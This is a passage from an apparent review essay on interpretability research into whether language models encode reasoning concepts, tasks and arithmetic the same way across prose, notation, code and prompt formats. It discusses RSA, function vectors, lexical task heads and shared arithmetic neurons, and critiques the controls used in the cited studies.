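Form can account for most of the variance even if its effects lie in very few directions. Each notation has one average activation, and the differences between 15 averages span at most 14 directions. The 96.8% of variance due to form therefore lies within 14 of the space's thousands of dimensions. Subtracting each notation's average removes this variance without changing the differences between circuits. A probe can do much the same by giving those directions zero weight.

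*Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* reports a similar effect for information that a model needs for its next prediction. It examines seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the late layers of the smaller models, a few dominant directions hid this predictive structure from a global measure, and the structure reappeared once the researchers removed those directions. This structure is not the content of equivalent problems, but the geometry is the same.

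There is also evidence that models often represent meaning in few dimensions. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* reports that, across 11 models, high-level semantic information lay in low-dimensional subspaces and linear boundaries could separate six scientific topics. However, texts about different sciences also use different words, so testing whether such a subspace captures content requires the same content in several forms.

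### Eighteen reasoning concepts in six forms

Yuan and Su designed their 324 texts to test this. The texts cover 18 concepts from arithmetic, logic, relations between things, causation and space, including remainders, De Morgan's laws and mental rotation. Their five models have 1.6 to 8 billion parameters and were not trained to follow instructions. In the full activations, concept RSA peaked far below form RSA, although probes could often identify the concept across forms.

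The RSA scores exaggerate the gap between form and content, because the two have different maximums. Spearman's correlation with a table of zeros and ones can't reach 1 when few pairs share the attribute. If q is the share of pairs that do, the highest possible score is approximately

√(3q(1 − q)).

Each text shares its concept with 17 of the other 323, so q is 0.053 and the maximum concept score is 0.39. It shares its form with 53, so the maximum form score is 0.64. Mistral-7B's concept score of 0.20 is 52% of its maximum, and its form score of 0.53 is 83%. The form score is still higher after this adjustment, but it is about 1.6 times the concept score, down from more than 2.5 times.

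The concept scores peak between a quarter and just over halfway through the layers. Yuan and Su also looked for activation coordinates that respond about equally strongly to all six forms, and found the highest proportion, 20 to 23%, in the middle layers. But they set the threshold at the 90th percentile, so about a tenth of all coordinates pass it in any model. A coordinate that never changed would also pass, despite carrying no content.

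### Extracting a subspace for content

To isolate content from form, Yuan and Su averaged the activations for each concept at each layer across 18 texts, three examples in each of six forms. Every average contains the same mix of forms, so a constant effect of form cannot make the averages differ. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to the 18 concept averages and kept the top ten directions.

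The four invented activations from the previous section show why this works. The activations for the answer 42 were (1, 5) in English and (1, −5) in Python, and those for 32 were (−1, 5) and (−1, −5). Averaging over the two forms gives (1, 0) for 42 and (−1, 0) for 32. These averages differ only in the content coordinate, so the method picks the direction (1, 0) and discards the form coordinate. The method also removed most of the effect of form in the real models.

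| Model | Concept RSA, full → 10 dimensions | Form RSA, full → 10 dimensions | Cross-form probe accuracy, full → 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.6B) | 0.100 → 0.317 | 0.430 → 0.118 | 32.7% → 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.126 → 0.357 | 0.501 → 0.056 | 52.8% → 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.150 → 0.367 | 0.485 → 0.009 | 59.8% → 68.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.200 → 0.366 | 0.529 → 0.008 | 60.3% → 70.5% |
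| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.165 → 0.368 | 0.525 → 0.015 | 53.9% → 71.9% |

The concept scores in the ten dimensions are 82 to 95% of the maximum. They are partly inflated because the method uses the concept labels to choose the directions and then measures the same texts. Even if all the activations were independent random numbers, each text would make up one eighteenth of its own concept's average. With thousands of dimensions, that is enough to make nearly every text closer to its own concept's average than to the others. Real activations vary along fewer directions, so the effect should be smaller, but ruling it out requires testing concepts that weren't used to choose the directions.

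Yuan and Su also ran this test. They left out three, six or nine concepts, extracted the subspace from the rest and calculated the concept RSA for the ones left out. The maximum possible score is higher when the scored texts cover fewer concepts, because more pairs of texts then share a concept. The table adds this maximum, assuming that each score covers only texts about the concepts left out.

| Concepts left out | Maximum RSA | GPT-2 XL | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
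|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 9 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The raw scores are much higher than the 0.10 to 0.20 for the full activations, and Yuan and Su conclude that the subspace captures reasoning in general. The improvement is smaller relative to the maximum. GPT-2 XL goes from 26% of the maximum in the full activations to between 48 and 55% for new concepts, and Llama goes from 43% to between 51 and 58%. Mistral improves least, from 52% to between 52 and 62%. So removing form helps with new concepts, but the near-perfect separation in the main results applies only to the concepts used to build the subspace.

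The probe results for new concepts are harder to interpret. Accuracy was 38 to 45% with three concepts left out and 29 to 36% with nine. Yuan and Su compare both with a chance level of 5.6%, which is right if the probe chooses among all 18 concepts. If it chose only among those left out, chance would be 33% with three concepts and 11% with nine.

### Does the model use this subspace?

To find out whether the ten directions affect the output, Yuan and Su replaced only that part of the last token's activation. If B is a table whose ten rows are the directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others, the new activation is

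h_patched = h_target + BᵀB(h_source − h_target).

Multiplying by BᵀB keeps the part of the difference that lies in the subspace and removes the rest. In the invented example, B is (1, 0), the source is (1, 5), which is the English problem with the answer 42, and the target is (−1, −5), which is the Python program with the answer 32. Patching from the source into the target gives (1, −5), which has the content of the source and the form of the target.

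In the experiment, however, the source and target always expressed the same concept, so the patch had little content to change. It preserved 90 to 96% of the likely next tokens, but replacing ten random directions preserved even more. Replacing the ten highest-variance directions preserved only 60 to 74%, and replacing the whole activation preserved the fewest. Yuan and Su argue that the subspace scores well because its information is compatible across forms.

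Differences in how much each replacement changes the activation could produce the same ranking. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, ten random directions contain on average about 0.2% of the squared difference between two activations. The directions with the most variance contain far more, and the whole activation contains all of it. A fair control would replace ten directions that are unrelated to concepts but change the activation as much as the concept directions do.

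The reported 95% intervals don't help interpret the overlap scores either, because every model's score lies above its own interval. For example, Mistral's score is 0.955, but its interval runs from 0.91 to 0.94. The scores and intervals may come from different selections of layers, but Yuan and Su don't explain the discrepancy.

Removing the directions completely is a better test of whether the model uses them. Yuan and Su measured the effect as a KL divergence, which is 0 if the next-token probabilities stay the same and larger the more they change. Removing the ten concept directions changed the output (0.05 to 0.43), but much less than removing just five form directions (0.70 to 2.02). In Llama, removing the form directions had about 21 times the effect. Yuan and Su don't report what happens when they remove ten random directions, so it is unclear how much of the concept directions' effect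 is specific to concepts. It is also uncertain whether that effect is related to reasoning, because the texts are meant to state their own conclusions, which leaves the model nothing to infer.

### Prose, mathematics and code

The results of replacing the whole last-token activation varied widely between pairs of forms. With English as the source, 65 to 73% of the likely next tokens remained when the target was mathematical notation, but only 16 to 22% did when it was Python. Yuan and Su suggest that the main divide is between declarative forms, which state facts, and procedural ones, which give instructions.

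The results for Chinese don't fit this explanation well. English and Chinese prose are both declarative, yet patching from English into Chinese preserved only 27 to 50%, which in every model was less than patching into mathematics preserved. The scores may instead depend on which tokens normally come next. A model may continue a Chinese text in Chinese and a Python function with a line break or more code, so activations from an English sentence would favour the wrong tokens even if they represented the concept the same way.

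The versions also differ in content, which may explain part of the gap between prose and code. In the published example of modus ponens, the Python version is a function that returns q if p is true. It doesn't include the premise that p is true, so it has no conclusion, unlike the English text and the formula. The English text is also about rain and wet ground, which the other two versions don't mention.

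A high average overlap across layers is weak evidence for shared content, because later layers can undo a patch made in an early layer. The earlier positions still contain the target text, and attention heads can copy its information back to the last position. Consistent with this, Yuan and Su found that overlap falls when the patch is made in later layers, which leaves fewer layers to undo it. Patching in an activation for a different concept would show how much overlap occurs without shared content. If activations from an English text about mental rotation preserved as many tokens in a formula for modus ponens as activations from an English text about modus ponens, the 65 to 73% overlap would not be evidence of shared concepts.

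### The path through a deduction

Researchers can compare how activations change from one step of an argument to the next instead of searching for content directions. In *The Geometry of Reasoning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to write 30 logical templates with 8 to 16 steps each, then rewrite them for 20 topics, such as weather and sports, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They ran the resulting 2,430 sequences through six Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

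For each step t, Zhou and colleagues averaged the last-layer activations over the tokens in that step, with all earlier steps in view. They call this average, y_t, the position. The velocity is the change from the previous step,

Δy_t = y_t − y_{t−1}.

The curvature is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle through three points on the path. It is 0 if the points lie on a straight line and grows as the turn between them gets tighter.

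Taking differences removes anything that stays constant throughout a sequence. Suppose an English deduction passes through (0, 5), (1, 5) and (3, 5), and its Japanese translation through (0, −5), (1, −5) and (3, −5). The positions are far apart, but the velocities are (1, 0) and then (2, 0) in both languages. The curvature also matches, since both paths are straight.

The real paths show a weaker version of this pattern. The table gives cosine similarities for position and velocity and correlations for curvature, each as a range across the six models. In the last column, the models read the steps in random order.

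| Measure | Same logic | Same topic | Same language | Same logic, steps shuffled (Qwen3 0.6B only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.21–0.44 | 0.24–0.46 | 0.74–0.89 | 0.30 |
| Velocity | 0.15–0.19 | 0.06–0.08 | 0.07–0.09 | 0.02 |
| Curvature | 0.46–0.58 | 0.10–0.13 | 0.12–0.17 | 0.02 |

Position depends mainly on language, while velocity and curvature are most similar between sequences with the same logic. The pattern is similar in all six models. Zhou and colleagues conclude that logic controls the velocity of the path and that the models have learned logical structure beyond the surface of the text. But a velocity similarity of 0.15 to 0.19 is low, so most of the change at each step differs between versions of the same deduction.

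The similarity that does exist may have a simpler cause. The versions follow one template, so each step probably has a similar length and sentence type in every topic and language. An average over fewer tokens depends more on each one, which makes the path jump further around short steps and affects both velocity and curvature. A model might also recognise a sentence as an assumption or a conclusion without following the inference. Shuffling the steps can't distinguish these explanations, because it also stops sentence lengths and types from matching across versions. A more informative control would keep the length and type of every sentence but change which premises support the conclusion.

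Even if that control confirmed the role of logic, the results wouldn't show whether a model whose paths match across two versions of a problem is more likely to solve both. The models only read finished deductions, and Zhou and colleagues explicitly exclude generation and the accuracy of answers from their study.

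## Is a task encoded the same way in different prompt formats?

Most of the texts in the last section stated their own conclusions, so the models did not have to work them out. To answer a question, a model must also recognise which task the prompt sets. Different prompts can set the same task, such as finding the opposite of "salty".

| Format | Prompt | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | hot → cold, big → small, salty → | sweet |
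| Instruction | The antonym of salty is | sweet |
| Multiple choice (after some solved questions) | salty → ? (a) early (b) sweet (c) tall (d) green | b |

A model could form one internal signal for "give the opposite" in all three formats, or a different signal for each. Most researchers look for this signal in the attention heads, because only these heads can carry information from the examples or the instruction to the last position, where the model predicts its reply.

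### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that adding a single vector can make a model give opposites. Their smallest model, GPT-J, has 6 billion parameters and 448 attention heads. They first ran it on prompts with solved examples of a task, kept the prompts it answered correctly, and averaged each head's output at the last position. They then patched these averages, one head at a time, into runs with scrambled examples, where "hot" might come with "small", and measured the gain in the probability of the right answer. This gain, averaged over prompts and tasks, is the average indirect effect, by which Todd and colleagues ranked the heads. The top ten in GPT-J lie mostly in the early and middle layers and attend mainly to the answers in the examples, such as "cold" and "small". The function vector for task t is the sum of their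 average outputs,

v_t = ā₁(t) + ā₂(t) + … + ā₁₀(t).

Todd and colleagues added v_t to the residual stream at the last position, about a third of the way through the layers, while the model processed a single word with no examples. GPT-J then produced the right antonym 48% of the time. Across six tasks, adding v_t raised GPT-J's average accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2's from 8% to 84%. These figures cover only words that the model gets right when given ten examples.

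The antonym vector can't contain the answer "sweet", because it is an average over prompts with many different answers. It also loses most of its effect when added in late layers. From this, Todd and colleagues conclude that it triggers a computation in the layers that follow. The logit lens turns the vector into words such as "lesser", "counterpart" and "negate", but these words capture little of what makes it work, since a vector built to match its 100 most likely tokens gave the right antonym only 5% of the time.

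*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes a way to build function vectors without corrupted prompts. The method uses how far each head's output deviates from an expected average, which takes one run per prompt.

The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave the antonym 0.3% of the time without the vector and 68% with it. In 20 other prompt layouts with no examples, adding function vectors raised average accuracy over the six tasks from 6% to 40%. Todd and colleagues take this as evidence that function vectors are robust to the form of the input. But every test used a vector extracted from prompts with examples in one layout. The tests show that later layers respond to this vector in many contexts, but not whether the model forms the same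 vector when the task comes in another format.

### One relation in open-ended and multiple-choice prompts

To find out, researchers have to extract a function vector from each format and compare the vectors. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson did this in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) for Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Their 2026 study, the source of the head-by-head RSA scores discussed earlier, adds Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion parameters. It covers seven relations: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. Each relation appears in 50 open-ended prompts in English, 50 open-ended prompts in French or Spanish, and 50 multiple-choice prompts in English.

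In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, function vectors within one question type were nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90. For a single relation, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity close to 0). Language mattered less, since open-ended prompts in different languages still clustered by relation in the 2025 study. Multiple-choice prompts formed their own cluster even when the model had to write out the chosen word, so the difference doesn't come from replying with a letter.

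Opiełka and colleagues conclude that a function vector encodes something like "antonym in multiple-choice format". They argue that cosine similarity would reveal a shared code for "antonym". But a large difference in form can make the cosine similarity low even when the code for content is identical, as in the invented activations (1, 5) and (1, −5). A probe trained on open-ended prompts and tested on multiple-choice ones could detect such a shared component.

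Patching between formats suggests that some information carries over. When Opiełka and colleagues inserted attention head outputs from multiple-choice prompts into scrambled English open-ended ones, the most effective head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23 on average. The gain was 0.41 from French to English, but at most 0.02 when the target was multiple choice. Three or four of the five most effective heads for open-ended targets were also among the model's top five function-vector heads, so mostly the same heads produce the effect, while their output changes with the format. Part of the 0.23 might arise because a head's output indicates only that the examples follow a pattern. Inserting outputs from a different relation would show how much of the gain is specific to the relation.

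### Concept vectors

Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose output depends on the relation rather than the format. They ranked the heads by their RSA scores for the relation and summed the outputs of the top-ranked heads into a *concept vector*. In the 2025 study, which used three heads, concept vectors for one relation had an average similarity of about 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

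As with Yuan and Su's ten directions, these numbers are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the heads and measured the grouping on the same prompts. The concept vectors also keep some trace of format. They clustered by surface features when the prompt had only one solved example, and grouping by relation became clear with two.

A correct concept vector doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In the 2025 study, the model answered 132 of 300 open-ended prompts wrongly, but its concept vectors sometimes encoded the right relation on those prompts too. For instance, the model might encode that the prompt calls for an opposite and still produce the wrong word.

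The method found no stable vector for "previous" or "next", but the formats for these relations were not equivalent. In one, the model had to answer "Monday" when given "Tuesday", which requires knowing the order of the days. In the other, it had to find the letter before an asterisk in a string such as ". a c . * b . d", which requires reading the string and ignoring the dots. The two tasks share little more than the word "previous", so a model could solve both without using the same internal representation.

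The heads that form concept vectors are mostly different from those that form function vectors. If one method picks K of a model's N heads and the other picks K at random, they share K²/N heads on average. The table compares this average with the overlap that Opiełka and colleagues found.

| Model | Heads in total | Shared in top 5 | Shared in top 20 | Shared in top 100 | Expected by chance in top 100 |
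|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0 | 1 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 0 | 4 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5,120 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2.0 |

No model has a head in both top fives, but chance alone would also produce almost no overlap there (0.03 heads or fewer). In the top 100, the overlap is about three to seven times the chance level, so the two rankings are related. However, very few heads have a measurable causal effect on their own, and most of the overlap is among lower-ranked heads that have little effect individually. The highest-ranked heads on the two lists appear to be different components.

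### Steering with "salty"

Opiełka and colleagues tested how each vector affects a model's output by using prompts that mixed English antonyms with translations from English into French. The last word was "salty". Without intervention, the 70-billion-parameter Llama gave a probability of 49% to the first token of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows the changes in these probabilities, in percentage points, after the researchers added an antonym vector from each format.

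| Format the vector came from | Largest gains with the function vector | Largest gain with the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French, open-ended | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The tokens "su" and "dou" begin *sucré* and *doux*, two French words for "sweet", so the function vector from French prompts conveyed the relation along with an instruction to answer in French. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mainly conveyed the format, in which answers come in brackets. The concept vector pushed the model towards "sweet" every time. With Spanish prompts, concept vectors from English examples pushed the model towards Spanish antonyms, so they seem to supply the relation while the prompt determines the language.

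Across relations, function vectors generally had a larger effect than concept vectors when they came from the same format as the test prompt, but they often lost that advantage when they came from another format. Concept vectors usually produced smaller gains, but those gains held up better across formats. The "salty" example may show concept vectors at their best, since the researchers used antonym prompts to choose the strength of the intervention and the number of heads.

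Concept vectors had almost no effect when the prompt contained only a word and no examples. They can strengthen a relation that the prompt already suggests but can't introduce a new one. The researchers also multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15 before adding them, so the model's response shows that later layers can use the signal when it is very strong, but is weaker evidence that they rely on it at its normal strength.

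### Instructions and examples

Multiple choice is an especially demanding test because it changes the reply as well as the prompt, but the correct reply to an instruction and to a set of examples can be exactly the same word. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared these last two formats on about 50 simple tasks, mainly in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

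They extended Todd and colleagues' procedure to instructions. Since an instruction has no examples to scramble, they replaced it with text of similar length and probability that was unrelated to the task, such as a passage from Wikipedia or the instruction for another task. In the best models, the resulting instruction vectors raised accuracy on single words from below 20% to above 50%.

The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had only 4 in common in the 8-billion-parameter models and 7 in the 3-billion-parameter models. Chance would give 0.4 for the 8-billion models, so the two sets are mostly different but overlap far more than chance predicts. Davidson and colleagues also built vectors from the heads chosen for one format and the outputs those heads produced in the other. These worked less well than the normal vectors, but heads chosen on instructions with outputs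 from examples usually did better than heads chosen on examples with outputs from instructions. If one mechanism served both formats, it should make little difference which format supplied the heads. Using heads with no role in either format brought accuracy down to the baseline or below, so the asymmetry isn't a result of using arbitrary heads.

In all but one model, adding the example vector and the instruction vector together worked better than adding either alone. Davidson and colleagues take this as evidence that the two carry complementary information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding both, so some of the gain comes from a stronger intervention. The study doesn't establish how much. The researchers also point out that their results don't rule out a common representation that function vectors fail to capture.

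### Heads that name the task

A year later, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a possible common representation. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, they applied the logit lens to the output of each attention head and found some heads whose output translates into a description of the task. They call these *lexical task heads*. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the output of one such head translates into "opposite" and "reverse" when the task is to find antonyms, and "multiple" when it is to form plurals.

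A head qualifies on a prompt if at least one of its ten most likely tokens is on a list of words that describe the task. It counts as a lexical task head for a format if it qualifies on at least 10% of the prompts. This standard is lenient. The result also depends on the word lists, although lists written by other language models picked out similar heads.

In that Llama model, an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads appeared with both instructions and examples. The average covers 17 tasks and includes only prompts that the model answered correctly. Copying can't explain the overlap, because an instruction may contain the word "opposite", but a list such as "narrow: wide; avoid: confront; push:" doesn't, so the model has to infer it.

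Yang, Li and colleagues tested whether the heads affect the answer by recording their average outputs on one kind of prompt and inserting them into prompts with no stated task, such as "Japan:". Outputs from "The capital city of … is" and from a list of countries and capitals raised accuracy by similar amounts. Outputs from a related task, naming a country's currency, didn't have this effect, even though the two tasks share some heads. A head can be active in two formats and still send different information in each, so these results are stronger evidence for a common signal than the overlap in heads alone.

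The intervention recovered from about 10% to 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. Yang, Li and colleagues amplified the heads' outputs to get these results, so the range describes what the heads can do when strongly activated. Measuring how much the model depends on them in normal use requires switching them off. The researchers regard the heads as only part of the mechanism.

### Why equivalent prompts can give different results

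These heads may explain why language models are sensitive to wording. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the same antonyms varied by a factor of four between prompts. Yang, Li and colleagues propose that equivalent prompts activate the same heads to different degrees. The lexical task heads influence a second group, the *retrieval heads*, whose output contains possible answers. If the signal for "opposite" is weak, the retrieval heads may favour another word that the model associates with the input.

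Prompts that led to correct answers activated more lexical task heads, and more strongly. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose along with the activation of these heads as the researchers added examples, but that might only mean that extra examples help the whole model. The researchers found stronger evidence by replacing the heads' outputs on failed prompts with amplified averages from successful ones. Some answers became correct, and more retrieval heads produced the right answer as the amplification increased. Since these prompts started at 0% accuracy, any change in accuracy had to be an increase, even if it came from a disturbance unrelated to the task. An equally strong signal from another task would therefore be a useful control here too.

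A prompt can also activate the wrong task. One of the researchers' examples reads "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". The intended task is to name each product's maker, so the expected answer is "Dodge". But the second pair, a missile and a country, also fits the task of naming a product's country, and the model answered "America". Such prompts activated the heads for "company" less and those for "country" more than unambiguous lists did. The two kinds of list aren't strictly equivalent, since even a careful reader would find the first kind ambiguous. The experiment therefore explains how a poorly chosen example can mislead a model better than it explains why a harmless rewording does.

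### Do the findings conflict?

Function vectors change with the prompt format, while lexical task heads send a similar signal whether the prompt gives instructions or examples. Yang, Li and colleagues found that the lexical task heads in Llama 3.1 8B hardly overlap with the top 20 function-vector heads, so both results can be true of the same model. The two results also cover different formats, because the main comparison of lexical task heads doesn't include multiple choice, where function vectors changed most.

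Ranking heads by causal effect tests one head at a time, so it can miss a group that only works together. This may be why the ranking omits heads that recover up to 90% of performance on some tasks. Suppose the retrieval heads respond once a signal reaches 5, and each of ten heads contributes 1. Restoring a single head would change nothing, while restoring all ten would produce the answer. Yang, Li and colleagues intervened on a task's lexical heads together, so they could detect such an effect.

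It is less clear how the groups are related. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept-vector heads may detect the task and function-vector heads carry it out, or that concept-vector heads may belong to an independent backup circuit. They found both kinds in similar layers. A head can only influence heads in later layers, so this fits the idea that the two kinds work in parallel. Concept-vector heads and lexical task heads might be the same components, since both respond to the task in more than one format. However, lexical task heads worked on prompts with no stated task and concept vectors barely did, though that difference could also come from the number of heads or the strength of the intervention.

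One experiment could distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would identify all three groups of heads in the same model using one set of antonyms, then test the model on a new set presented through examples, instructions and multiple choice. For each format, they would switch off the groups one at a time and then in pairs, replacing the heads' outputs with averages from other tasks. They would compare the resulting drop in accuracy with the drop from switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers. If concept-vector heads detect the task for function-vector heads, switching off the concept-vector heads should weaken the function vector and reduce accuracy, and restoring the function vector should restore accuracy. If either group can compensate for the loss of the other, the model should still perform the task with one switched off but fail with both off. If lexical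 task heads carry a signal necessary in all formats, switching them off should reduce accuracy on antonyms in every format, including multiple choice.

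## Do equations, word problems and code use the same arithmetic neurons?

In Llama models, a shared group of MLP neurons in the later layers helps perform addition whether the sum is written as an equation, a word problem or a line of Python. The earlier steps, in which the model identifies the operation and gathers the numbers, seem to depend more on the form of the problem.

### A bag of heuristics

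Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four models with about 6 to 70 billion parameters complete equations such as "226 − 68 =". They found that many MLP neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers, and many of these neurons directly raise the scores of the results that fit. They call this collection a *bag of heuristics*, and found that the models use it instead of a general procedure like column subtraction or a memorised table of answers.

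For example, one neuron in layer 24 of Llama 3 8B responds when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180. Suppose there were two more neurons, one that responds to results ending in 8 and one that responds to results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Each of the three would add 1 to the score of every number that fits its pattern.

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 | Total |
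|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 98 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only 158, the right answer, fits all three patterns. No neuron has to do the whole subtraction. The last digit of the result depends only on the last digits of 226 and 68, the remainder depends only on their remainders, and the range depends mostly on their approximate sizes.

In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer in the second half of the network, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to at least one kind of pattern, such as a range, a remainder or a particular digit. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on the sums that fit it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and fell less on other sums. Several patterns support each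 answer, so the model can often still answer correctly without one of them.

The model's mistakes don't seem to come from a shortage of relevant neurons. Sums it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than sums it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support.

### Finding the neurons in three formats

All of these sums were equations. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, also looked for the same neurons in word problems and Python code, using Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. For each format and operation, they collected up to 200 problems that the model solved, and used half to find neurons and half to test them. Every answer was a whole number from 0 to 999, which these models treat as a single token.

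Naganna and colleagues first trained probes to read the answer from the activations. In the 8-billion-parameter model, probe accuracy at the last position passed 50% at layer 19 in all three formats. The formats also passed 50% together in the smaller models. Each probe covered only one format, so these results show only that the answer appears at the same depth in each. The researchers then limited their search to the last position and, in the largest model, to layers from 16 onwards.

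Replacing every neuron's activation one at a time would take too long, so they ranked the neurons in two stages. The first stage, attribution patching, estimates the effect of a replacement as

effect ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a.

In this formula, a is the neuron's activation on the original problem and a′ is its activation on a problem with a different answer. The quantity m measures how far the model's preference moves towards that other answer, and ∂m/∂a is the rate at which m changes with the activation. For example, if a is 2, a′ is 5 and m increases by 0.1 per unit of activation, the estimated effect is 0.3. This estimate is quick to calculate for all neurons at once, but it assumes that m changes linearly with the activation. In the second stage, Naganna and colleagues took the 2,000 highest-ranked neurons in each layer, measured their effects directly by replacing their activations, and kept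 the 200 with the largest effects.

The overlap between formats is the number of neurons on all three lists divided by the number on at least one. It peaked when each list contained about 50 to 100 neurons per layer, then declined as the lists grew. Random lists would overlap more as they grew, until every list contained all the neurons. The decline therefore suggests that the formats share a small core of neurons, while other neurons matter more in one format than in the others.

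For addition, the largest model had 784 neurons shared by all three formats. If they come from the top 200 in each of 16 layers, they make up about a quarter of each format's list. That is far above chance, since random lists of that length would share fewer than one neuron in total. But the other three quarters of each list are missing from at least one of the other two. Nikankin and colleagues compared different operations, all written as equations, and the overlap they report implies that two operations share about 70% of their top neurons. The two studies rank neurons differently, and two lists naturally share more than three do, but changing the format clearly has a substantial effect.

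The shared neurons tend to respond to similar patterns in each format. For addition, 54% of them received exactly the same labels in all three formats, compared with 5% when the labels were shuffled. The average exact match across the four operations was 31%. Partial matches were more common, because one neuron can have several labels.

Most of the neurons' labels describe the result rather than the operands (the input numbers), by almost four to one in the addition equations. Some of these neurons may therefore help to produce a number in any task, even one that needs no calculation. Testing them on prompts that ask the model to repeat "158" would show how many are specific to arithmetic.

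### Keeping and removing the shared neurons

To find out whether the shared neurons are sufficient, Naganna and colleagues replaced the activations of all other MLP neurons in the later layers with averages. They scored the result by dividing the correct answer's logit, its score before conversion into a probability, by the highest logit of any token. They then calculated

faithfulness = (s_kept − s_none) / (s_full − s_none),

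where s_kept is the score with only the shared neurons intact, s_full is the score of the full model, and s_none is the score with all attention heads and MLP neurons replaced by averages. For addition and subtraction, faithfulness approached that of the full model when the lists contained about 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Multiplication and division improved more gradually. In every format the shared neurons did better than the same number of random ones.

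High faithfulness doesn't always mean correct answers. If the right number has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, the score is 0.95 but the model gives the wrong answer. Some of the recovery may come from the attention heads and early layers, because the baseline, s_none, removes them while the test leaves them in place. The improvement over random neurons is therefore more informative than the faithfulness score itself.

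The reverse test provides better evidence of a shared mechanism. Removing only the shared neurons quickly reduced faithfulness in all three formats, while removing random neurons had little effect. However, most neurons contribute little to arithmetic, so random neurons are a weak comparison. A stricter test would remove equally influential neurons that appear on only one format's list. If the shared neurons do the calculation in all formats, removing code-specific neurons should reduce faithfulness on equations much less than removing shared ones does.

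### Repairing a failed equation

Naganna and colleagues also tried to correct the model's mistakes. They chose pairs of numbers for which the model solved the Python program or word problem but failed on the equation. Then they copied the activations of the shared neurons, only at the last position, from the successful run into the failed one. The table shows how often the model then got the equation right.

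| Operation | From code to equation | From word problem to equation |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Over 97% | Over 97% |
| Subtraction | Over 97% | Over 97% |
| Multiplication | 80–85% | 80–85% |
| Division | Variable | About 90% |
| All, with random neurons | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |

Addition and subtraction reached these rates with lists of about 50 neurons per layer. Recovery for division from code fell as the lists grew, perhaps because the longer lists included neurons that behave differently in code.

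Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures across formats come from differences in how one shared circuit activates, not from separate circuits. The random control supports part of this conclusion, because it shows that recovery depends on which neurons are replaced, not just how many. They also describe a mismatched control, which takes activations from a problem with different numbers, but they discuss only the random control.

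Neither control rules out that the patch copies a finished answer. The replaced neurons extend from layer 16 to the end of the model, and a probe can already decode the answer at layer 19. Because each neuron always adds the same vector, neurons that favour 158 in a Python program will also favour it in an equation, even if the model would normally solve the equation with other neurons. A patch from a mismatched donor with the answer 94 would fail to produce 158 whether it copied the donor's answer or restored a calculation with the donor's numbers. Transferring a single operand, as in the marble example with the answer 45, would distinguish copying an answer from restoring a calculation.

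The patch also can't show why the equation failed. The late activations would be wrong if the model had misread the operation or if a number had not reached the last position, and they might be wrong if equations relied on a separate circuit that had produced an error. The recovery rates Naganna and colleagues report are also for repairs to equations, which require the least interpretation. Repairing failed word problems would be a better test of whether wording affects the calculation.

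The researchers identified the neurons on problems the model solved, so different neurons may matter when it fails. They also studied only one family of models, and Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that split numbers into separate digits may calculate differently.

### How the operation emerges from a word problem

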